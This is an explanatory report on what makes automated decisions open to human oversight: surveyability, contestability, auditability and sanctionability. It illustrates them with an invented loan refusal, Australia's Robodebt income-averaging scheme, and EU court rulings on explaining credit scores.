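# Which properties an algorithm needs for human oversight of automated decisions: surveyable, contestable, auditable, sanctionable

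## Four properties of an algorithm and the purposes of transparency

Banks, benefits offices, employers and health insurers use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that employees then largely follow. This report calls both automated decisions. Lawmakers and scholars expect humans to oversee these decisions, and they want the systems to have four properties that make oversight possible. A system is surveyable if a person can follow its whole rule, contestable if the person affected can challenge a decision, auditable if an outsider can test the system, and sanctionable if a human can approve a decision beforehand or penalise those responsible afterwards. Calls for "transparency" often treat these properties as one, though a system can have one and lack the others.

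An invented example helps distinguish the four properties. Dora Lind, a self-employed plumber, asks a bank for €15,000 to replace her van. The bank's system gives up to 40 points for income, 30 for repayment history, 20 for years in the trade and 10 for years at the same address. Lind gets 34, 5, 17 and 2, a total of 58, and the bank refuses anyone below 60. The bank's overseer, the employee who reviews the results and approves or overrides them, sees the 58 and lets the refusal go out.

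Two things have gone wrong. The 5 for repayment history comes from the unpaid debt of a previous tenant at Lind's address. With her own history, she would have 28 on that line and 81 in total. The address line also takes points away from recent immigrants, although the bank's immigrant customers repay as reliably as its other customers.

| If the system is | Lind | The overseer | An outside auditor | A court |
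|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyable | can redo the sum and find the 5 | can see which line sank the application | can read the address line and suspect it | can ask whether the law allows each line |
| Contestable | can see the debt on her file and get the refusal reversed | receives evidence that the file lacked | can study which challenges succeeded | has a record of the challenge and the reply |
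| Auditable | may learn of faults that her own refusal cannot reveal | learns how often the scores mislead | can compare thousands of applicants | receives evidence of a pattern |
| Sanctionable | deals with a bank that has something to lose | can withhold approval before the letter leaves | can report to a body with power to act | can impose a penalty on the bank |

Lind could trace her 58 points without learning how the address line affects other people, and an audit of thousands of files might never reveal the previous tenant's debt.

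### Surveyable: from proofs to models

A system is surveyable if it is simple enough for a person to grasp the whole rule and trace a decision through it by hand. The term comes from the philosophy of mathematics and a dispute over the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977. They assumed a smallest map that needs five colours, showed that any such map must contain at least one configuration from a fixed list, and then ruled out each configuration in turn. According to Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, the list had 1,834 cases and the proof took over a month of computer time. Nobody has checked the cases without a computer. Appel recalled that at an early talk, people over forty distrusted a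 proof by computer, while people under forty distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculation.

Two years later the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the result changed what a proof is. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. A traditional proof is convincing, formalizable and surveyable, but this one is not surveyable. Confidence in it depends on trusting a machine, which is an empirical matter, so the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof, and that a proof nobody can follow is still a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that long calculations by hand had always been partly empirical. Duede and Davey follow a different reply, from Tyler Burge, that the program extended Appel and Haken's reasoning much as memory does, because it did what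 they would have done themselves, only faster, and they understood what it was doing at each point.

Secco and Pereira note that Tymoczko wavered between seeing a proof at a glance and checking it line by line. They borrow a distinction between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp why the steps suffice. Lind can add four numbers and still have no idea why years at an address should bear on whether she repays a loan.

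Duede and Davey argue that mathematicians can gain knowledge from an opaque neural network, whose reasoning they cannot survey, if a proof-checker whose workings they understand passes its output. Lending has no comparable checker for whether Lind should have had the loan. People also want more than correct answers. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, deny that formal correctness is what gives a proof its value. They recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment of an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought it would be disastrous for mathematics, because new methods and concepts come out of the search for proofs. A flawless credit oracle would have a similar but lesser defect, because it would refuse applicants correctly without giving them a reason.

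Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, brought a similar idea to machine learning, where a program derives its rule from past data. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time from the input and the model's parameters. This is close to surveyability. Lipton separates it from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, and from algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. For some simple models, for example, one can prove that training settles on a single solution.

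Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its kind. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. An intuitive reading of a model can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model may link vaccination to higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also accounts for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following one path from input to output does not make a whole model transparent, because a baffling program may still have one easy path, such as one that stops immediately with an error message. Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in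 a particular run, including the hardware and data used. Each can exist without the others, and one alone may be enough for a given goal.

Some faults are visible only at the level of the run. Creel's example is a score that predicts reoffending from prior arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the bias enters with the data, and examining the algorithm or the code won't reveal it. Lind's false debt is the same kind of fault. Even if the bank printed its points table on the refusal letter and published its code, only someone who had seen Lind's file could find the previous tenant's debt.

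The points table is an interpretable model, meaning that people can understand the model itself. If the bank had used a large neural network, it could still have sent Lind reasons, but they would have been a post-hoc explanation, produced afterwards by a separate method. One well-known method, LIME, feeds a model many variations on a case, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near that case. The formula gives a readable list of factors but doesn't make the network any simpler. Lipton grants that such explanations can be informative, and points out that people also explain their own decisions this way, without reporting how their brains worked. But the list describes an approximation of the network, so Lind would need another reason to believe that it matches what the network did.

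### Contestable and auditable

A decision is contestable if the person affected has the information and the procedure needed to get it reversed when it is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) emphasizes information that supports a demand to revoke the decision, while *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) emphasizes an impartial review by people with guaranteed access to the record. Lind needs both. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) counts the personal data that a model used among the evidence owed to people in her position, and she probably could not begin a challenge without it.

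Lipton suggests that an explanation supports a challenge only if it makes claims that could turn out false and refuting them can change the decision. "Repayment history: 5 points, because of an unpaid debt at this address" meets the first condition, but "your profile does not meet our criteria" does not. Whether the second condition is met depends on the bank's procedures. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) found that organisations and members of the public responding to a government discussion paper on AI also focused on procedure: human review, enforceability and redress.

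Contesting a decision differs from seeking recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and taking steps to get a better one next time. Lind is two points short of the 60 she needs. If she stayed at her current address until her address line rose from 2 to 4, she would get her van, but a stranger's debt would still be on her file.

Auditability serves outsiders who want to test how a system behaves across many cases. A system is auditable if its makers and users have built and documented it to allow such tests. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes the audit, an independent evaluation based on evidence, from auditability, the design features and organisational processes that make an audit possible. In practice, auditability has long meant detailed documentation, a technical interface through which outsiders can probe the system, and terms of use that permit them to, all of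 which *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (2018) names.

None of this requires a simple or visible model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a cryptographic audit trail for a system whose model stays hidden, but acknowledges that the trail alone would not prevent discrimination or make human oversight effective. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods independently check its results. Lenders are less able than astronomers to check their results, because a bank does not observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan.

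### Sanctionable: approval and penalty

To sanction something can mean to permit it or to punish it, and these require different arrangements. For approval, a human must agree before a decision takes effect, whereas a penalty falls on those responsible after a bad decision. The bank's overseer can withhold approval but cannot fine the bank. A court can make the bank pay, but only long after the letter has gone out. The overseer can also judge a decision only from the information they see, which in Lind's case was a two-digit number.

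The penalty sense of "sanctionable" belongs to a theory of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because a bank can publish a great deal without any particular body being there to scrutinise it.

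Bovens includes vetoes among the consequences, since a forum may block or amend what an actor decides. This makes penalty and approval similar, but they remain distinct. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, whereas an overseer who approves refusals in advance takes part in the conduct and may also have to answer for it.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the same structure to a bank whose computer system has refused a loan. The customer demands a justification, and the bank describes how its system works and why it suits the task. If the customer rejects this account, the bank may have to reconsider the case with a human agent or face a sanction. Binns then asks which justifications ought to count. The bank might cite the past successes of its machine-learning technique, the rigour of its credit test or even, fancifully, divine providence,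 and a customer might doubt any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards settle the matter, but if the customer's standards do, one person with unusual views can block accurate and careful lending. Binns's solution is public reason, the idea from political philosophy that those who exercise power must justify it by principles all reasonable people can share, such as equality of opportunity.

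That establishes what a good justification is, but not who enforces the demand for one. Lind can judge the bank's reasons inadequate, but her judgment has no consequences for the bank unless a court, regulator or ombudsman backs her.

### The model and the practices around it

None of the four properties is purely a feature of software. Surveyability comes closest, but even a four-line points table is not surveyable if a bank keeps it secret. Contestability, auditability and sanctionability depend more on records, appeal procedures and legal powers. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) describe automated decision-making as a process with human and technical parts that starts before a decision and continues after it, and they argue that regulators often learn too little about the rest of this process from explanations of the model.

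A bank may tell its regulator that a person approves every refusal, but nothing in the model could confirm or refute this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) discusses a similar claim, that a person approves every external email an AI system sends, and concludes that the claim is undecidable where the required records are missing. Without logs, even a fully surveyable system can be impossible to audit. A bank can also keep excellent logs of a system that applicants cannot challenge.

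### What transparency is for

*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines something as transparent to an audience when relevant and understandable information about it is available, accessible and sufficient for that audience's purpose. The paper adds that complete transparency of the algorithm itself is not always necessary or sufficient. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, also holds that the information needed depends on the audience, and gives the example of a loan-scoring system. The teller who types in an application needs to know what kind of entry each field takes, while the engineer who maintains the system needs to know which internal variables turn those entries into a risk estimate.

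Six purposes recur, and each corresponds to something that a person might want to know about Lind's refusal:

- Finding errors: is the debt hers, and does the program add up correctly?
- Reversing a wrong decision: what must she show, and to whom, to get the loan?
- Planning for the next decision: what could she change before she applies again?
- Checking fairness across a population: do recent immigrants lose points for no good reason?
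- Assigning responsibility: who let the wrong debt into the file, and who let the refusal stand?
- Justifying the use of power: may a bank decide about people in this way at all?

Information that serves one purpose of transparency can be useless for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that what would justify using a model on a whole population may differ greatly from what one person needs to understand and act on a decision about herself. Whether an algorithm is transparent enough therefore depends on the purpose. For each purpose, we have to ask which properties are necessary, so that the purpose fails without them, and which set of properties is sufficient, so that nothing more is needed. Access to the debt entry and a reviewer with the power to correct it seem enough to reverse Lind's refusal, and a full understanding of the points table seems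 unnecessary. That holds when the rule is lawful and one fact is wrong. If the rule were unlawful, correcting her file would leave the fault in place for every other applicant.

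## Robodebt: a simple rule that produced unlawful debts

The rule behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, so correcting one person's file did not help anyone else. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, used an automated calculation to reclaim benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The arithmetic was basic, yet the scheme lasted four years, even though government lawyers, a tribunal and an official watchdog all examined it in that time.

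The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted.

### Spreading a year's pay over 26 fortnights

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. Employers, however, reported pay to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The department had compared these totals with recipients' own declarations for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year and contacted each recipient. If that did not resolve the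 mismatch, they required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, the department began treating the employer's total as enough to raise a debt. It wrote to recipients and told them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the total, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. It then recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

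Suppose, as a simplified example, that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $200. A worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work and draws benefit for the other 13. The system averages the year's pay of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. That is $800 above the threshold, so it claims back $400 for each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or $5,200 in all. The worker actually owes nothing, because they had no income in those fortnights.

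A second worker earns 1,000 dollars every fortnight of the year, draws benefit in 13 of those fortnights and declares no income. This worker does owe 5,200 dollars.

| | Uneven earner | Steady earner |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in each of the 13 benefit fortnights | 0 | 1,000 |
| Pay in each of the other 13 fortnights | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for the year | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | 1,000 | 1,000 |
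| Debt that the system claims | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Debt that the worker owes | 0 | 5,200 |

The division is correct in both cases. But nobody could tell from a total of 26,000 dollars which of the two workers had been honest, because the total omits the one fact that matters in law, the pay in each fortnight.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. It works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The department also added a 10 per cent surcharge, which it called a recovery fee, and this would bring the uneven earner's bill to 5,720 dollars.

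### A fault that lawyers saw in advance

Because the rule was surveyable, people found the fault quickly. In late 2014, before the first trials, the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, consulted its own lawyers. The lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with a law that counted actual fortnightly earnings. In February 2015 officials told ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation would be needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

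The online system went into full use in September 2016, and the department was soon sending out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. In December the national council of welfare organisations wrote to the minister, pointing out that averaging produced wrong debts. By January newspapers had reported many examples.

Recipients had a harder time because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that people who did not know the basis of a debt could not assess whether it was wrong, and so could challenge it only with great difficulty.

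Even people who knew the rule and could follow the calculation had to compare it with the Social Security Act 1991 to tell whether it was lawful. A lawyer quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that an annual figure cannot satisfy anyone about what a person earned in a particular past fortnight. The rule's clarity made the breach easier to spot, but spotting it did not give anyone the power to end the scheme. The people who had that power wanted the savings. The scheme was the largest part of a budget package that was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the commission described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers.

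### Old payslips and ignored rulings

Recipients could contest a debt, but they had to disprove it themselves. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the project had shifted complex fact-finding from the department to individuals, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). The recipient with uneven earnings would have needed payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

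The department wrote to old addresses, and some recipients first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Its trials in 2015 had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. A person who confirmed a correct yearly total online got no warning that the system would average it and raise a debt.

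Those who persisted could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent reviewer of government decisions, and they often won. The commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt because the department had used averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have ruled it out. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives a slightly different count of 424 rulings against the department. It also records that on 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful.

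The department applied each ruling only to the person who had brought the case and went on averaging everyone else's pay. It did not appeal Carney's decisions or the similar ones that followed, so it avoided a higher ruling on the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, which made them easier to ignore. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

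Social security law required the head of the Department of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. But the Department of Human Services did not refer the rulings as it should have, and Social Services took little interest until mid-2018. Outside solicitors then wrote in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but neither department had the draft finalised or acted on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge who approved a later class action settlement, who thought the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. Contestability helped the people who won their cases, but hundreds of successful challenges did not change the rule.

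### An audit that protected the scheme

An outside audit should have been able to do what individual appeals could not. The Ombudsman's office opened an investigation in January 2017, four months after the full launch, and the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, reported in April. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) lists faults in usability, transparency, planning and testing. But Glenn found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports, and concluded that its business rules accurately reflected the law.

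Part of the problem was how Glenn understood accuracy. The system did calculate accurately from the information it had, as the uneven earner's 5,200 dollars shows. Three months later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) came closer to identifying the fault, stating that the same calculation was now using different information.

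Glenn's office had also asked whether averaging was lawful, but it relied on the departments under investigation for the answer. The Department of Social Services first sent a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the lawyers' doubts from 2014 and falsely claimed that the process had since been changed to resolve them. Glenn left a draft passage on legality out of the published report. According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, the commission held that Glenn should have included the passage anyway, and that the investigation "did more harm than good".

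Ministers then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman's office raised the legal question again in 2018, but the Department of Human Services persuaded it to leave the question out of its 2019 follow-up report. Auditors had access to the system's rules throughout, but they lacked independent legal advice and the resolve to publish their doubts.

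### Approval without the relevant facts

Robodebt's designers deliberately removed human approval of individual debts, because the savings depended on using fewer staff. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. Under the old procedure, an officer could have asked the uneven earner's employer for pay records and seen the 13 fortnights without work.

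Putting a person back at the end of the process would not have been enough, though. In 2015, employees handled the cases in a manual version of the scheme, and they also raised debts from the employer's total when recipients did not respond. The old officers had protected people because their job was to gather evidence before deciding. An employee who must accept an average as proof can approve a wrong debt as readily as a computer can. Reviewers elsewhere have similarly approved flagged cases without knowing why they were flagged.

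Cabinet, meanwhile, approved the whole scheme in 2015 on the basis of a proposal that concealed the use of averaging.

### The courts, the money and the officials

Two Federal Court cases in 2019 changed the government's position. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with uneven income. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping this would end the case, instead of defending the method and getting a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, who concluded in September that an average proved nothing without evidence of steady earnings over the same period.

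That advice led the government to settle the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says the government conceded in November 2019 that it had acted unlawfully in raising her debt by averaging, adding the surcharge and seizing her tax refund. With both sides' consent, the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Amato received A$92 in interest. Shortly before, the minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts from averages alone.

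A class action began the same month. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would lose on one of its main claims, and the government then promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice* estimates that about 433,000 people had debts raised against them, while a former minister puts the number at some 526,000 in Shorten, *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

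In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the settlement as interest for certain members of the class. The court approved a second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The litigation funder appealed in August over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September Parliament passed a law, covered in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The law protects the compensation of about 125,000 people from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts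 to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The individuals responsible faced much lighter consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. Both had retired, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and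 later prime minister. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the other investigations the royal commission recommended are also complete.

The government stopped averaging incomes because it faced losing in court, after appeals and audits had failed to end the practice. This came too late to spare most of the people affected, and taxpayers bore the cost.

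### Reforms since the royal commission

Two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, under which people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle, but on these two it promised only to consider acting, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Nothing had changed on either by April 2026, according to an opinion article in The New Daily that month.

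Other reforms have gone further. The commission wanted Cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and officials to have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman. The NACC reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. These address the two deceptions that the NACC found. Carney, the former tribunal member, judges in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms as a whole protect individual rights better and have some untested potential against systemic harm, but do little about the deeper structural causes.

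The New Daily article also describes newer government assessment programs in which reviewers, even at the tribunal, can only order a fresh assessment, and the system then makes the decision again. If this is right, a person could win a review and still face the same faulty rule.

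## Credit scores in Austria and Germany: what an explanation must contain

The department did not explain in its Robodebt notices how it had calculated a debt. In the European Union, people facing an automated decision can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data protection law in force since 2018. The law describes this explanation in only a few words, and much of the argument over their meaning has come from credit scoring. A credit agency calculates the score, a different company rejects the customer, and the agency often treats its method as a trade secret.

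### The right to an explanation and the right to contest

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and get a copy. If the organisation also makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. (The EU's AI Act has its own right to explanation.)

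Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

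All of this depends on the word "solely", which let credit agencies argue that the rules did not apply to them. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank usually could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An applicant could therefore be left without an explanation from either.

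The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In that case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A lender therefore can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal letter. The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be, so an applicant may still have to show how the lender used the score.

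### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The 2023 ruling settled who must give the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay.

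CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had disclosed only a score and the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court found that the score disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the phone company had received an assessment that she could not afford ten euros a month.

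A statement that the factors were weighted equally is a poor explanation even when it is true. A person's age and address can count equally towards a score while the agency gives her 90 points for one and 10 for the other. CK could not tell which facts had counted against her, or how a different address would have changed the result. She also could not check whether the statement was true.

### What the expert wanted CK to receive

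The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, sex and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had given CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

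With these, CK could have recalculated her score. But an agency could supply a formula it never used that happens to produce the right number for her. The expert therefore asked for a fifth item, a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

An invented example shows why other people's scores matter. An agency scores people on age, sex and address, and tells an applicant that each counts for a third. In fact address counts for 80 per cent, and age and sex for 10 per cent each.

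| | Value for age | Value for sex | Value for address | Score with equal weights | Score with the real weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Another customer | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 39 |

The applicant's own score is 50 under either rule, so her recalculation matches and she has no reason to suspect anything. Equal weights would give the other customer a score of 60, but the agency's records show 39, so the claim is false. Many formulas fit a single score, and each further score rules some of them out.

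The test requires both the other customer's data and their score, and that customer also has privacy rights. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify the explanation, and what should happen if providing it would reveal other people's data or a trade secret.

### An explanation that a person can use

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and its result in their case. The right is mainly meant to let them use the safeguards in Article 22, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

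The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the official translations. Some stress that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it is intelligible. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. An organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that is concise, easy to find and easy to understand.

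An agency therefore can't meet this requirement by sending someone a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't withhold an explanation on the grounds that its system is complicated. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. A later section discusses the limits of this approach.

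The Court also dealt with CK's contradictory scores. If the agency had never shown her the profile it gave the phone company, she could demand a copy under the ordinary right of access, which lets people check that the data about them are correct. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable result it had sent her.

The expert wanted CK to be able to prove an explanation true or false, while the Court wanted her to understand it. A statistician could readily verify an explanation given a formula with value intervals and a year of other people's scores, but most people refused a phone contract could do nothing with this material. They could use a plain explanation such as "your address lowered your score, and two more years there would have raised it enough", but the agency could have made it up. The judgment requires the agency to explain what it "actually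 applied", and CK cannot tell from a short summary whether it has done so.

The Court objected only to a complex formula as an explanation. If the whole rule is a short table of points, that table could itself be a concise and intelligible explanation, and the person could use it to repeat the calculation.

### Trade secrets go to a judge

For more complex systems, the Court left part of the checking to public bodies. If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A court can order full or partial disclosure.

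EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula may well meet these conditions, but that alone no longer justifies refusing access. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a national law cannot fix the result in advance. The GDPR's preamble also states that protecting trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

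In CK's case, this means that a judge or regulator could examine the comparison scores without passing them to her. This division of labour is workable because data protection authorities can demand the information they need and their staff have a duty of secrecy. But CK then depends on an official with the time and expertise to test a scoring formula. Her dispute had already been through a regulator, two Austrian courts and a city administration. More than five years after the 2019 ruling in her favour, the Court of Justice sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

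### A score that consumers can work out themselves

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA launched a new score that needs less explaining. It has twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points, and consumers can calculate it themselves. The criteria include how long someone has lived at their address, the age of their oldest credit card and how often companies have recently enquired about their credit. By its own account, SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany, and companies routinely check the credit of people opening a bank account or signing a phone contract.

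The new score is meant to replace six scores that SCHUFA produced for different industries, but most companies have not yet switched. According to SCHUFA, around 25 per cent of the companies that used the old scores have adopted the new one, as have eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to be using the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally need to notify their supervisor and obtain its approval before they switch, so the transition runs until the end of 2028. Until then, a company can still refuse a consumer on the basis of an old score, even if the consumer has calculated the new one correctly.

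### What a points table reveals

Suppose Marta Kern, 35, applies for a phone contract. The company refuses anyone with fewer than 550 points. An invented credit agency calculates her points from the following table, which is much shorter than SCHUFA's.

| Criterion | Points available | Entry on Kern's file | Points given | True entry | Points due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years at current address | Under 2: 40; 2 to 9: 110; 10 or more: 180 | 1 | 40 | 6 | 110 |
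| Age of oldest credit card | No card: 30; under 15 years: 120; 15 or more: 200 | No card | 30 | No card | 30 |
| Credit enquiries in the past year | 4 or more: 20; 1 to 3: 90; none: 150 | 2 | 90 | 2 | 90 |
| Unpaid debts | Any: 0; none: 370 | None | 370 | None | 370 |
| Total | | | 530 | | 600 |

Kern can find the mistake in a minute. The agency recorded that she has lived at her address for one year, but she has lived there for six. Correcting the entry raises her score from 530 to 600, above the company's threshold. Like Lind, she needs to see her own file, but she doesn't need an expert, a comparison list or access to anyone else's data.

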